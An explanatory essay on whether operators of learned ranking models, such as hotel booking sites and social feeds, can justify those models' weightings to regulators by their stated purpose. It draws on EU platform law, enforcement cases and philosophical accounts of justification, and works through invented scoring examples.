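# Can a learned ranking model be justified to a regulator by its purpose?

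## Ranking models, their weightings, and what it means to justify them

A ranking model puts items in order. Search engines use one to sort web pages, shops to sort products and social networks to sort posts. Lenders use credit scores, which are closely related, to sort applicants by how likely they are to repay. Most ranking models give each item a score and then sort by the score. The *weighting* of a factor, such as price or distance, is how much it counts towards the order.

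For a long time people wrote scoring formulas and set the weights by hand, so a designer could defend a weight by explaining what it was for. In a *learned ranker*, a computer fits the internal numbers to data, and nobody chose most of them. Regulators in the European Union and the United States still expect operators to account for the factors that mattered. An operator could try to defend the system as a whole instead, arguing that it has a good purpose, that they trained it for that purpose, and that the weightings are whatever the purpose turned out to require. The strength of that defence depends partly on how the weightings were produced.

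### From candidates to an order

Nearly all large search systems work in stages, as *A Survey of Model Architectures in Information Retrieval* (Xu, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes. A fast, crude model scans the whole collection, which may hold billions of documents, and keeps a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A slower, more accurate model then scores only those. For each candidate, the system computes *features*, measurable properties of the item, the searcher or the match between them, such as the nightly price or the number of past bookings. A scoring function turns the features into one number.

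The classic hand-written scoring function is BM25, a text-search formula from the 1990s. For each word that the query and the document share, it adds an amount that grows with how rare the word is and how often the document repeats it, with a correction for long documents. One of its two adjustable constants, *b*, usually lies between 0.5 and 0.8. We can explain what *b* is for. Long documents repeat words partly because they are long, and *b* sets how heavily to discount for length.

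Now take an invented hotel site. Its declared purpose, meaning what the operator tells the world the ranking is for, is "good value for travellers". It scores each hotel from 0 to 1 on three factors: price fit (how well the price suits the traveller's budget), guest reviews, and the commission that the hotel pays the site. The designer sets the weights at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1:

score = 0.5 × price fit + 0.4 × reviews + 0.1 × commission

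Hotel A gets 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.02 = 0.71. Hotel B gets 0.30 + 0.32 + 0.05 = 0.67, so A comes first. The designer can defend most of these weights. Value depends largely on price, and reviews count because a cheap, dismal room is not good value. The weight of one tenth on commission is harder to defend because it does nothing for travellers. The designer would have to admit a second purpose, which is keeping the site in business.

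Suppose the site then lets a computer choose the weights that best predict revenue, and the computer arrives at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

| | Price fit | Reviews | Commission | Score with hand-set weights | Score with weights fitted to revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | **0.71** | 0.60 |
| Hotel B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.67 | **0.63** |

B now wins. Nobody at the site decided that commission should count three times as much as before.

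The new weights are still visible, but they are easy to misread. Price fit has the largest weight, and commission adds less to B's score (0.15) than either of the other factors (0.24 each). Yet commission put B on top, because an item's rank depends on the other items' scores as well as its own. B trails A by 0.12 on price fit but leads by 0.06 on reviews and 0.09 on commission, so A would win again if the two hotels had the same commission. *Faithfully Explaining Rankings in a News Recommender System* (ter Hoeve, Odijk and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point with a three-item list, in which the feature that adds most to the top item's score could not have moved that item from first place, whatever value the feature took.

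### Where learned weights come from

Training a ranker starts from examples. Each one pairs a set of features *x* with a label *y*, which records how good the item was for that search. Human judges may supply the labels, or the operator may take them from logs of clicks and purchases. The computer then adjusts the parameters θ of a scoring function *f* to make the average penalty small:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ( f_θ(x_i), y_i )

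Here *n* is the number of examples and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. *Pointwise* training predicts each item's label separately. *Pairwise* training takes two items from the same search and learns which should rank higher. *Listwise* training optimises the order of the whole list, usually with a measure that gives the most weight to the top positions. *Handling Position Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Hotels Search* (2020) gives a practical reason for preferring pairwise training. Hotels in Boston attract more clicks than hotels in Maine, and a pointwise model has to learn this difference even though no traveller will see the two in one list.

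The operator's intentions enter a learned ranking model almost entirely through the labels. Airbnb, the home-rental site, is a well-documented case. Its first search ranking was a hand-written scoring function, which its engineers replaced with boosted decision trees (many small yes/no trees whose outputs add up) and then with a neural network. *Applying Deep Learning To Airbnb Search* (Haldar, Abdool and colleagues, 2018) describes how they trained the network. They labelled the listing that the guest booked 1 and every other listing the guest had seen 0. They then formed pairs of one booked and one unbooked listing, and weighted each pair by how much swapping the two would change the quality of the list, so that moving a booked listing from second place to first counted for more than moving it from tenth to ninth. Nobody specified that low prices or good reviews are desirable, so the network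 had to learn from bookings whether they were.

A typical version of the network had 195 inputs feeding a layer of 127 units, which fed a layer of 83. These layers have about 35,000 connections, each with its own weight. Every unit adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum on only if it is positive. The effect of a price change on the final score therefore depends on which units the other inputs have switched on, which differs between listings and between searches. No single number in the network is the weight of price. Haldar and colleagues tried to split the final score into a share for each input, and concluded that "there was no clean way to separate the influence" of one input once it had passed through such units. They also removed features one at a time and retrained the network. The losses in performance looked like ordinary noise between training runs, possibly because the remaining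 features made up for the missing one.

In *How we work* (2025), Booking.com tells its customers in plain language that clicks, bookings, cancellations, reviews, price and commission are among the influences on its default order, and that the importance of each can change with the property and with how people use the site. A *language-model ranker* is even further from the hand-set formula. The operator gives a large language model the query and the candidates and asks it to order them, sometimes without training it on any of the operator's own labels.

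### Explaining an order and justifying it

An *explanation* describes why the model produced a given order, while a *justification* gives reasons why it is acceptable for the model to produce such orders. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) adopts a definition in which a justification "explains why a decision is good" but does not necessarily describe how the decision was made.

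Courts have long worked with a gap between how a decision was reached and what justifies it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that a judge owes the parties the facts, the legal provisions and an argument that connects them, and that nobody asks for a record of the judge's firing neurons, mood or wandering thoughts. Górski uses the philosophers' terms *context of discovery* (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and *context of justification* (what supports it), and argues that a refused borrower who receives a list of model weights has been given the first when they needed the second. Similarly, "Commission has a weight of 0.3" is true of the refitted model, but it doesn't tell the owner of hotel A why commission should have that weight.

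The case against Trivago, a hotel price-comparison site, shows that a ranking formula can be explained in detail without being justified. For each hotel, Trivago gathered offers from several booking sites and displayed one far more prominently than the rest. Its advertising promised Australians the "ideal hotel for the best price". When Australia's consumer regulator sued, two experts analysed the scoring formula in closed court. Both knew its inputs, and Trivago's expert, David Parkes, also had its internal weights. One minor component, a score for the quality of the booking site's landing page, remained unexplained. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), Parkes altered the inputs and observed which offer came top. He put the relative importance of the offer price at 45.5 to 60.0% and that of the fee the booking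 site paid per click at 33.8 to 44.8%. The regulator's expert, Victor Bajanov, fitted a second model to the offers that had actually won, and put the fee at 52.9 to 59.2% and the price at about 1%.

So even having the formula did not produce one agreed set of weightings. The trial judge saw no need to choose between the two methods, because they addressed different questions and the fee was very significant under both. The offer in top position was the cheapest only a third of the time. The court found that Trivago had misled consumers, and the ACCC's *Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers* reports the eventual penalty. More detail about the formula would not have helped Trivago, because the formula served a different purpose from the one Trivago advertised.

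The reverse case is a ranking that its operator can justify but not explain, and Airbnb's comes close. *Learning to Rank for Maps at Airbnb* (2024) reports that when Airbnb's ranking engineers looked at pairs of listings and tried to pick the one a guest had booked, they were right 70% of the time, while the model was right 88% of the time. People who cannot match the model's choices are unlikely to be able to give good reasons for each of them, but the model's record is itself a reason to rely on it. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call this *epistemic* justification. It rests on a track record over many cases, so it does not require anyone to understand how the model works, provided that the test data are plentiful and resemble the conditions of use. They separate it from *moral* justification, which concerns fairness, legitimacy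 and the well-being of those affected. The 88% result is only an epistemic justification, because it shows that the model can predict what guests book but does not establish whether a site ought to rank by that.

Suppose the invented hotel site ranks hotels with an opaque network, that surveys of returning guests show they got better value than under any formula its staff could write, and that no class of hotels is unfairly shut out. That would be a respectable justification for the network, even though it doesn't explain how the network ranks hotels.

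Not everyone would accept a justification by purpose. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as part of justification, and on that view an operator who cannot give an explanation has not fully justified the model. Huang and Grote hold that justification concerns the use of the model as a whole, for everyone it may affect, but they note that Dishaw disagrees and requires the reasons for the particular decision. The owner of hotel A would probably agree with Dishaw.

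### Three senses of purpose

"Purpose" can mean the declared purpose, the training objective or whatever the trained model in fact favours. The *training objective* is the measurable quantity, such as clicks, bookings or repayment, that engineers fitted the model to predict or increase. On the refitted hotel site, the declared purpose is good value for travellers and the training objective is revenue. The trained model in fact favours a mixture in which a high commission can outweigh a poor price.

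Philosophers of technology draw a related distinction between *effect function* and *purpose function*. An electric screwdriver's effect function is to turn screws, while its owner's purpose function may be to hang a painting. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) applies the distinction to machine learning, where a system can perform its effect function without contributing anything to its makers' purpose.

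In the hotel trade, the declared purpose and the training objective usually differ. Booking.com describes its recommendations as a way to help people discover properties they will like. *MERIT* (Quan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a ranker built for the Chinese travel site Fliggy, states that such platforms "focus almost exclusively" on raising the rates at which people click and book. Its ranker is meant to reward hotel quality as well. Quality has no direct measure, so the ranker uses a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in, that combines nine indicators, including the hotel's total sales, its stock of unsold rooms, how often it refuses orders and the quality of its pictures. Guest reviews are not among them. The index may be a sensible measure of what makes a hotel a good business partner, but it is quite different from what a traveller means by quality.

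What a ranking favours in practice is a separate matter, and outsiders can sometimes measure it. For *Do Ranking Boosts Harm Consumers and Competition?* (2023), the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority collected 443,232 search results from one large, unnamed travel site in the autumn of 2020. A hotel's position had little relation to its price or review score, but was closely related to whether it paid extra commission for a boost. The authority's statistical model put an average big-city hotel in 397th place without paid boosts and in 114th with both kinds that the site sold. The authority had no data on clicks or actual demand, and it warns that price could matter even where no correlation appears. The boosts may also be a rule that the site applied on top of a learned score, which would matter to someone trying to justify the learned part, though not to a traveller using the site.

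### The argument from purpose

With these senses apart, the operator's reply becomes an argument with three premises:

1. The declared purpose is legitimate.
2. The training objective expresses the declared purpose.
3. The model learned the training objective.

Therefore the model's weightings are justified.

The first premise is often the easiest to defend, since few people object to good value or relevant results, but it can still fail. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* discusses systems that classify photographs of faces to detect criminality. Theories of crime give reason to reject that purpose before anyone looks at the model.

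The second premise fails on the refitted hotel site, where revenue replaced value. It can also fail by accident. Huang and Grote recall a medical case in which developers used health costs as a proxy for health needs, and the two diverged. Airbnb's engineers trained a network to predict long views of a listing's page alongside bookings, because the two were correlated in the data. In live tests, long views rose sharply, but bookings did not change. The pages people viewed for a long time included expensive homes, listings with descriptions that were hard to read, and listings that were just funny.

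As for the third premise, a model may rely on its inputs in ways its makers did not expect. Haldar and colleagues, for example, found that the listings one version ranked highest had much the same reviews as those it ranked lowest.

It is also questionable whether a model's purpose can justify its particular weighting. While developing their network, the Airbnb team had two other kinds of model that did about as well on test data but promoted quite different listings. All three served the same purpose and learned from the same bookings. If that purpose justifies their weightings equally, it cannot explain to a host why one model moved their listing down. Perhaps it does not need to, if anyone can demand only a ranking that works.

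The most permissive of four views holds that an operator can justify a ranking model by proving that it serves a legitimate, openly stated purpose. A more demanding view requires the operator to show how much each factor contributed to the order, using *feature attribution*, a family of methods that divide a model's output among its inputs. The strictest view rules out opaque models, on the ground that people can justify only a model they can read. The fourth requires the operator to defend the model's tested behaviour, not its inner workings. For example, an auditor raises one hotel's commission, holds everything else fixed, records how far the hotel climbs in the ranking, and asks the booking site to defend the change.

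## What the law asks designers of rankings to justify

If the invented hotel site operated in the EU, it would have to give the owner of hotel A some reasons for how it ranks hotels, but it would not have to explain hotel A's own position. This requirement comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019), which protects businesses that depend on online services to reach consumers. It has applied since July 2020 to marketplaces, app stores, search engines and some social media. The Regulation defines ranking as the relative prominence of goods or services, or the relevance given to search results, whatever technology produces it, so the same rules cover neural networks and formulas.

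### Marketplaces must give reasons, search engines need not

Article 5(1) requires a marketplace to state in its terms and conditions the *main parameters*, meaning the factors that most affect the order, and "the reasons for the relative importance of those main parameters" over other parameters. Article 5(2) requires a search engine to publish its main parameters and their relative importance, but does not mention reasons. So the hotel site would have to explain why price counts for more than reviews, while a search engine would only have to say which signals count for more.

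Article 7 contains a similar difference, which suggests the legislators intended the distinction. A marketplace that treats its own products differently from other sellers' must disclose the main economic, commercial or legal considerations behind that treatment, but a search engine need only describe the treatment.

Operators don't have to publish their algorithms, or details that would be reasonably certain to let people manipulate the results and harm consumers. But under the recitals, the Regulation's explanatory preamble, they can't withhold the main parameters on the ground of commercial interest, and the description they give should at least be based on "actual data on the relevance of the ranking ...". An operator that reports only what it intended its model to do doesn't meet that standard.

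All this concerns the ranking in general, but Article 4 entitles a seller to individual reasons, citing specific facts, when a marketplace decides to restrict that seller's listing. Under the recitals, lowering a listing's rank can count as a restriction. The owner of hotel A would struggle to use Article 4, since nobody made a decision about that hotel. It fell because the site refitted its weights. Unless the site is a small enterprise, and so exempt, the owner could still complain under Article 11 and receive an individual reply in plain language, but Article 11 doesn't explicitly require the reply to explain the ranking.

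Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, also requires platforms to give reasons to all their users, including travellers. A platform must state in its terms and conditions the main parameters of its recommender systems, which include systems that order search results on the platform. The statement must explain why the platform suggests certain information to a user, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

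### What would count as a reason

Neither law defines what counts as a reason. The closest thing to a definition is the European Commission's *Guidelines on ranking transparency pursuant to Regulation (EU) 2019/1150*, published on 7 December 2020, as Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidance on ranking parameters used by online platforms* reported. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means. They are also slightly inconsistent, since points 2 and 22 imply that search engines must also give reasons, while points 40 and 95 keep to the Regulation's distinction between platforms and search engines.

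Point 15 of the guidelines restates that providers should determine ranking in a non-arbitrary manner, for the sake of predictability. If "arbitrary" means capricious, a learned ranker meets this standard easily, because it applies one scoring function to every hotel and its weights came from evidence. The standard is harder to meet if there must be a reason for each hotel's place. At Airbnb, for example, a listing's place depended partly on which of three about equally good models the engineers released. The first, weaker meaning fits the rest of the guidelines better, since point 14 leaves providers free to choose their parameters and point 63 allows them to shuffle results at random, so long as they disclose the shuffling where it matters to the order.

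Point 22 calls for a "second layer" of information beyond a bare list of factors, and suggests that a company describe the internal "thought process" by which it identified its main parameters. Point 41 suggests starting from "what drove the design of the algorithm in the first place", such as a wish that consumers should find goods that are local, cheap or of high quality. This is the best official support for the argument from purpose. A team that trains a ranker on bookings can give its actual reasons for choosing bookings as the label and for building features for price and reviews, and can say what it hoped travellers would find.

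This advice has a gap, though. The thought process in point 22 is about how the company *identified* its main parameters, and points 44 and 96 return to the same idea. Suppose the hotel site runs some tests, discovers that commission is one of the three strongest influences, and lists it. The site has then explained why commission is on the list, but not why it should have so much influence. The Commission says a company could "also derive" the second kind of reason from the first, but doesn't show how. The problem hardly arises with a hand-set formula, because the designer who gave price a weight of 0.5 knows both that price matters and why. Someone who has only measured a learned ranker knows that price matters but may have no idea why.

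Point 46 helps operators of learned rankers because it does not require them to disclose exact weights, which they could not get from a network anyway. A rough order of importance might be enough. But even a rough order depends on how importance is measured, as the disagreement between the Trivago experts showed, and neither the Regulation nor the guidelines prescribe a method.

Point 47 most weakens a defence that rests on purpose alone. The main parameters that a provider names must be "a true reflection of what determines ranking", and a provider cannot just say that algorithms using artificial intelligence determine it. If the hotel site says it ranks by value because it set out to offer value, but commission decides the order of many closely matched hotels, the statement is false whatever the designers intended. The designers can find out what determines the ranking only by measuring,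 for example by changing the inputs to the finished model, as Trivago's expert did.

Point 68, on machine learning, is the hardest to apply. It tells providers to determine whether machine learning is a main parameter, and suggests that they describe how large its impact is, whether it affects all the main parameters equally, and how often it may change them. This advice suits a site that computes a score with hand-written rules and then adjusts it with a learned component, because the site can compare the order with and without the adjustment. That comparison isn't possible for a ranker learned end to end, because machine learning determined how much influence price and reviews have rather than adding a separate influence of its own. The operator of such a ranker could still say how often it retrains the model and how much the order usually changes when it does.

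Retraining a ranking model can change its main parameters. Under point 46, a provider must then revise its description, even if the change is gradual and results from deep learning. A marketplace's description is part of its terms and conditions, and the Regulation requires at least 15 days' notice before those change. The hotel site would therefore have to test a retrained model before release and, if commission had become a main parameter, hold the model back until the notice period ended, rather than correct the page afterwards. Most retraining would probably leave a general description true, which makes the burden lighter. Search engines must keep their descriptions up to date but don't have to give advance notice.

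The guidelines are stricter about vague words. Under points 98 and 99, a provider that names "quality" as a main parameter should make clear what goes into it. An EU site with a quality index like Fliggy's would have to give hoteliers some idea of what the index includes. Under point 60, users should also be able to tell when a factor they would expect to matter is missing, such as guest reviews, which Fliggy's index leaves out.

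The Commission comes close to asking for a justification when payment affects ranking. If payment is among the main parameters, Article 5(3) requires an operator to describe how it affects ranking, and point 101 recommends adding the business rationale. The invented site could write that hotels paying higher commission rank higher because commissions fund the site. Hoteliers may dislike that reason, but Article 5 doesn't require it to be a good one. Point 107 also suggests a simulator that lets a seller see the likely effect of paying more, and a learned ranker can drive one as well as a formula can.

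### Must somebody have reasoned about the weights?

Winston Maxwell and Bruno Dumas (2023), in *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology*, interpret the duty to give reasons as assuming that someone arrived at the weights by reasoning. If they are right, a learned ranker fits the law badly. The hotel site's commission weight rose to 0.3 because that value helped to predict revenue. This explains what caused the weight, but it was never anyone at the site's reason for ranking hotels that way.

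The wording gives their reading some support. Article 5(1) refers to reasons, the recitals to a "reasoned description", and the guidelines to a thought process. But the Regulation's definition of ranking applies whatever technology is used, and the Commission discusses deep learning in the guidelines without suggesting that using it puts an operator in breach. Airbnb was already ranking homes with a neural network before the Regulation existed, and it would be odd if the legislators had made such systems unlawful without saying so.

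A more workable reading is that the reasoning lies in the decisions people make. They choose the training objective, the labels and the features, and they decide whether to release the model once they have seen what it favours. The decision to release seems to matter most. A site that measures the influence of commission, argues about it and releases the model anyway has adopted that weighting, and a hotelier can fairly ask why, even though nobody picked the number. If the site never measured that influence, it has no reasons to give and can only say what it hoped the model would do. Under this reading, operators must do more than state a purpose, but they don't have to justify 35,000 separate connections. No court in the known cases has had to choose between the readings.

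### What regulators have enforced

The Regulation leaves enforcement to the member states and does not require them to impose fines. *P2B Regulation has teeth*, by the law firm BDK Advokati, calls it "dormant" until French and Italian authorities acted in 2025 (P2B means "platform-to-business").

France was better equipped than most countries because its consumer and competition authority, the DGCCRF, can order a company to comply and attach a daily penalty. It gave Amazon such an order in December 2021, with a penalty of €90,000 a day for up to 183 days. Amazon objected that the authority had no territorial power over a company based in Luxembourg. The Tribunal administratif de Paris rejected that argument in *Société Amazon EU SARL* (2025).

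On 3 July 2025 the DGCCRF ordered Booking.com to bring its terms into line with the Regulation, with penalties of up to €69.35 million for ignoring the order. The law firm BDK Advokati gives the deadline as 31 January 2026, but *Mise en demeure de Booking.com*, from the hoteliers' association GHR, gives 31 December 2025. Booking.com made 44 changes, which took effect on 29 January 2026. Ranking was one of several subjects, alongside notice periods, suspended accounts and the cost of mediation. According to BDK Advokati, the authority found that the terms did not meet the duty to describe the core factors behind the ranking and explain the significance of each.

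The booking site Agoda received a further French order on 31 March 2026, with a deadline of 9 October and possible penalties of €5.1 million. In its notice, DGCCRF (2026) reminds platforms that they must describe their main parameters "en justifiant l'importance relative" (while justifying their relative importance). A hotelier could cite the word "justifiant" if a site explained only what caused a parameter's importance, without justifying it.

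In the Italian case, the communications regulator AGCOM found on 6 November 2025 that Refurbed, a fairly small Austrian marketplace, had breached Article 5(1). Refurbed had disclosed its main ranking parameters only after the ranking was in use, so sellers could not consider them before signing up. It had since updated its terms, but AGCOM held that late compliance does not cure an earlier breach. AGCOM issued a warning for the ranking breach and reserved its formal order for the company's complaints system.

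In BDK Advokati's account of these two cases, the regulators dealt with missing, unclear or late descriptions. Neither regulator asked whether a stated reason was good, or tested a description against the ranker's behaviour. On 21 October 2026, the Commission also opened proceedings against Booking.com under the Digital Services Act over the risks of fraudulent listings and phishing, according to the European Commission's *DSA : la Commission enquête sur Booking.com* (2026). Belfiore (2026) reports in *Bruxelles ouvre une enquête sur les pratiques de Booking.com* that European authorities are also checking whether the site presents paid placements as advertising.

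### The proposed repeal

Article 5 may not last, because in 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the whole Regulation as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. It argued that newer laws cover the same issues and, according to BDK Advokati, noted that the Regulation had led to few formal complaints. Repeal would matter a lot to hoteliers because the Booking and Expedia groups take more than 85% of the bookings that European hotels receive through online travel agencies, according to the study described in The Hospitality Tribune's *HOTREC study finds Booking Holdings and Expedia Group capture 85% of Europe's* (2026).

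The member states' governments agreed their common position on the package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Four days later, the European Parliament still had no position, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). Both must agree before anything changes, so the Regulation remains in force.

Repeal would not end the duty to give reasons, because Article 27 of the Digital Services Act also contains it. The two articles bind different companies, although BDK Advokati calls their disclosures "nearly identical". Unlike Article 5, Article 27 exempts small companies. It also applies to online platforms, which the Act treats separately from search engines, so it would not directly replace search engines' duty to publish relative importance. The Commission wrote its 2020 guidelines to interpret Article 5, but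 the passages on thought processes and "true reflection" would still be useful for reading Article 27.

### Weightings in France, purposes in China

When a French public body uses an algorithm to reach a decision about someone, such as a place on a waiting list for social housing, that person can ask for the parameters and, where applicable, their weighting, as applied to their own case. The EU guidelines expressly do not require this. Article R. 311-3-1-2 of the French code on relations between the public and the administration sets out the rule, which protects legal secrets and doesn't require the authority to say why the weights are what they are. An official using a points system can copy out the points, but one using a neural network would need a method of dividing the applicant's score among the inputs, or would have to argue that "where applicable" means no weighting has to be given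 for a network.

France's Constitutional Council went further on 12 June 2018, in a ruling on a data protection bill (decision 2018-765 DC). It held that a public body may not base a decision about an individual solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the control and validation of the people responsible for it. Those people must understand the system and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it handled their case. A ranker that retrains itself every night with nobody checking would fail the first condition. A network that engineers trained, tested and then froze could pass it because it no longer revises its rules, but explaining in detail how it handled one applicant is much harder.

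China has a rule closer to the argument from purpose. Its provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since 1 March 2022, cover systems that rank, select and filter content. Article 16 requires providers to publish, in a suitable way, the basic principles, purpose and intent, and main operating mechanisms of their recommendation services. It does not require them to give reasons for particular weights. But publishing a purpose is not a complete defence in China either, because Article 8 requires providers to review their models and outcomes regularly and forbids models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

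### Four kinds of demand

These laws make different demands, and a learned ranker can satisfy some much more easily than others.

| Demand | Where the law makes it | What the operator of a learned ranker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Name the factors that matter | Article 5 for marketplaces and search engines; Article 27; French administrative law, which adds weightings | Measurements of the trained model |
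| Give reasons for the weights | Article 5(1) for marketplaces; Article 27 | An account of the design choices, and of why people accepted the weightings they found |
| Show even-handedness | Article 7, by disclosure only; the EU's Digital Markets Act, for the largest platforms | Comparisons between the operator's own products and similar ones from rivals |
| Prove fitness for the purpose | Rare in ranking law; some credit rules | Test results against a stated purpose |

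Credit law also requires lenders to name factors. A US lender must give a refused applicant specific reasons, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that people can demand an intelligible account of an automated credit score. Good reasons don't guarantee that a ranking is even-handed, since a site could have a sensible reason for every weight and still favor its own hotels. The Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms to favor their own services in this way, even if they admit it, and competition authorities in the EU and Britain have pressed Google about the same practice.

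Ranking law requires proof of fitness least often, though it is the demand that an operator relying on purpose would most like to face. US credit rules are a rare example, since they let a lender use an applicant's age as a predictive factor only in a scoring system that it has validated statistically. In China, operators must publish a purpose that a ranking could be tested against, but Article 16 doesn't require the test. In the EU, neither Article 5(1) nor Article 27 lets a platform offer proof that its ranking works instead of reasons for the weights. An operator who wants to rely on such proof has to persuade a regulator that trials showing that the weights serve travellers best are themselves a reason for the factors' relative importance. The wording leaves room for that argument, provided that the operator has also found out which factors the model relies on.

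## The view that a stated purpose and proof of fitness are enough

On the most permissive of the four views, the invented hotel site doesn't have to explain why commission has a weight of 0.3 if it proves that the ranking serves its stated purpose. Supporters don't consider this lenient, because they think the numbers inside a network are the wrong place to look for reasons, and that a published purpose with test results gives a regulator more to challenge than a list of weights would.

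### Understanding a ranker through its design

Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that critics who call a model a black box are looking at it too mechanically. People built the system for a purpose, chose its data and measure of success, and judged it good enough to release. An outsider can ask for their reasons without reading the model's weights. When an operator replies that nobody can understand its system, Kroll suspects that the operator has chosen to withhold information from outsiders or never did the work needed to understand it. Kroll calls it "malpractice" for a company to release inadequate technology and then claim that it is inscrutable.

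Kroll borrows two terms from logic. An *intensional* definition of a set gives the rule for membership, while an *extensional* definition lists the members. We can understand a ranker intensionally by learning its goals, its requirements and the alternatives its designers rejected, and extensionally by measuring its inputs, outputs and effects on people. Kroll wants both, because design documents can be wrong about how a system will behave once released, and outsiders rarely get to see them.

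At the hotel site, Kroll would first ask who decided to fit the weights to revenue, what other labels they considered and why they rejected them. Kroll would also ask whether a bad result would occur under only some of the alternatives or however anyone built the system. If the weight on commission would have stayed at 0.1 with labels based on travellers' satisfaction, then its rise to 0.3 came from choosing revenue, and the site has to defend that choice. In safety-critical fields, engineers write up their answers to such questions as an *assurance case*, a document meant to convince a sceptical expert that the system works as intended.

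Kroll has less faith in explanations of single decisions, because a system can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one, and people tend to trust answers from machines.

### Design publicity

In *Transparency as design publicity*, Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2020) build on Kroll's argument and specify four things an operator should publish. The hotel site could supply them as follows.

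| Part | What it covers | At the hotel site |
|---|---|---|
| Value transparency | The goal, the limits on pursuing it, and whom it benefits | Good value for travellers, with commission used only to fund the site |
| Translation transparency | How engineers turned the goal into something measurable, and why that way | The label is the traveller's rating of value after the stay |
| Performance transparency | The tests, the test data and the results | Ratings for stays that the model had not seen in training |
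| Consistency transparency | Proof that the same rule applied to everyone | The same model ranked every hotel, with notice of each retraining |

The main example for this view is a stadium that installs face recognition to keep out terrorists. The vendor might decide that turning away an innocent fan is as bad as admitting a terrorist, and so train the system for overall accuracy. Once the vendor publishes that decision, a security expert can object that missing a terrorist is far worse, without knowing how the network compares faces. A list of the facial features that mattered most wouldn't help, because the mistake, if it is one, lies in how the vendor weighed the two errors.

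Loi and colleagues raise an objection similar to Górski's. They argue that telling refused borrowers which features counted shows them what to change, but not why anyone should judge borrowers by those features.

This view has more difficulty justifying individual mistakes, since a ranker that works well on average will still treat some hotels badly. Loi and colleagues respond by drawing on the philosopher John Rawls's account of procedural justice, which holds that a distribution is just if it results from just institutions that officials apply impartially. They treat a model as such an institution. If its goals are justifiable, it meets them to a justifiable degree and the operator applies it consistently, then every decision it produces is justified, including the mistaken ones. They imagine a hospital that allocates scarce life-saving resources by lottery, until the person in charge recognises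 the head physician's son and skips the draw. In their view, anyone who asks for an exception to a model's decision is asking for the same kind of favouritism.

This is a good answer to a hotelier who wants special treatment, but it doesn't settle the choice between models that do equally well, such as Airbnb's three. Even if a site applies its chosen model with perfect consistency, those who lose out may still ask why it chose that one. Rawls's account allows this, since more than one tax system could be just. It seems tolerable if a hotel drops a few places in a list, but less so if it disappears from view for years.

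Design publicity also does not rule out ranking for profit. Loi and colleagues count profit as a legitimate goal in a market economy, so a site that announced "we rank by what earns us most" would satisfy the first part of design publicity.

### Medicines and aircraft parts

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it acts on the body. Regulators approve medicines mainly on trial results, and defenders of opaque models want those models judged the same way. Esade's *Regulating AI Policy Brief* (2024) cites the philosopher Alex John London, among others, for the point that computational techniques with no theoretical grounding can outperform existing medical practice. It also notes that regulators increasingly ask whether models should have to be open to human scrutiny before deployment. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine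 expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) gives a precedent from physics, citing the philosopher Paul Humphreys's observation that physicists used some Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a result by repeated random sampling, even though these were inscrutable in practice.

The comparison with medicine holds fairly well for testing whether a ranking works. A drug company tests a medicine for a named condition, in a defined group of patients, against a placebo or an existing treatment. A hotel site can do much the same, faster and more cheaply than a drug company, by randomly assigning travellers to one of two rankings and comparing how their stays turned out.

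But the comparison depends on measuring the right outcome. Medical trials sometimes measure a stand-in, such as blood pressure in place of strokes, and the stand-in can mislead, as long page views did at Airbnb. A tablet also stays the same after approval, whereas operators retrain their rankers and hoteliers rewrite their listings to rank higher, so an earlier trial may no longer describe the current system. Loi and colleagues accept this point. Where the stakes are high, they want operators to publicise each change from retraining and justify it by a considerable gain in performance.

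A more serious difference is that a patient both takes the drug and gets the benefit, whereas a ranking can lift one hotel only by pushing another down. Even a well-run trial on travellers can't establish that the site treated the hoteliers fairly, so their interests need a separate test.

Safety-critical design, as Kroll describes it, starts from *invariants*, properties that must always hold. In an aircraft, for example, moving a cockpit control should always move the matching surface on the wing or tail, so designers fit several actuators in case one fails. An inspector can test an actuator without any theory of the whole aircraft because the designers have already specified what it must do. "Good value for travellers" would need a similar specification before an inspector could test a ranking model against it.

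### A feed ranker in two layers

Social media feeds are a good test of this view because people choose some of the numbers and a network learns the rest. Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) calls the scoring formula a *value model*. On most platforms it is mainly a weighted sum of the chances that a user will act on an item in various ways:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted chance of action)

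The network predicts the chance of each user action, and the company chooses how much weight each action gets. In August 2026 the social network X, formerly Twitter, gave a weight of 0.5 to a like, 5 to a reply and 20 to copying a post's link, according to *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). Here are two invented posts, scored with those weights and then with the reply weight cut to 1.

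| | Like | Reply | Copy link | Score, reply at 5 | Score, reply at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.170 | **0.130** |
| Political complaint | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.001 | **0.245** | 0.085 |

The complaint ranks first when replies have a weight of 5, but the photo ranks first when they have a weight of 1. X also gave reports a weight of −234. If the reader had a 1 in 2,000 chance of reporting the complaint, its score would fall by 0.117, to 0.128, and the photo would rank first again.

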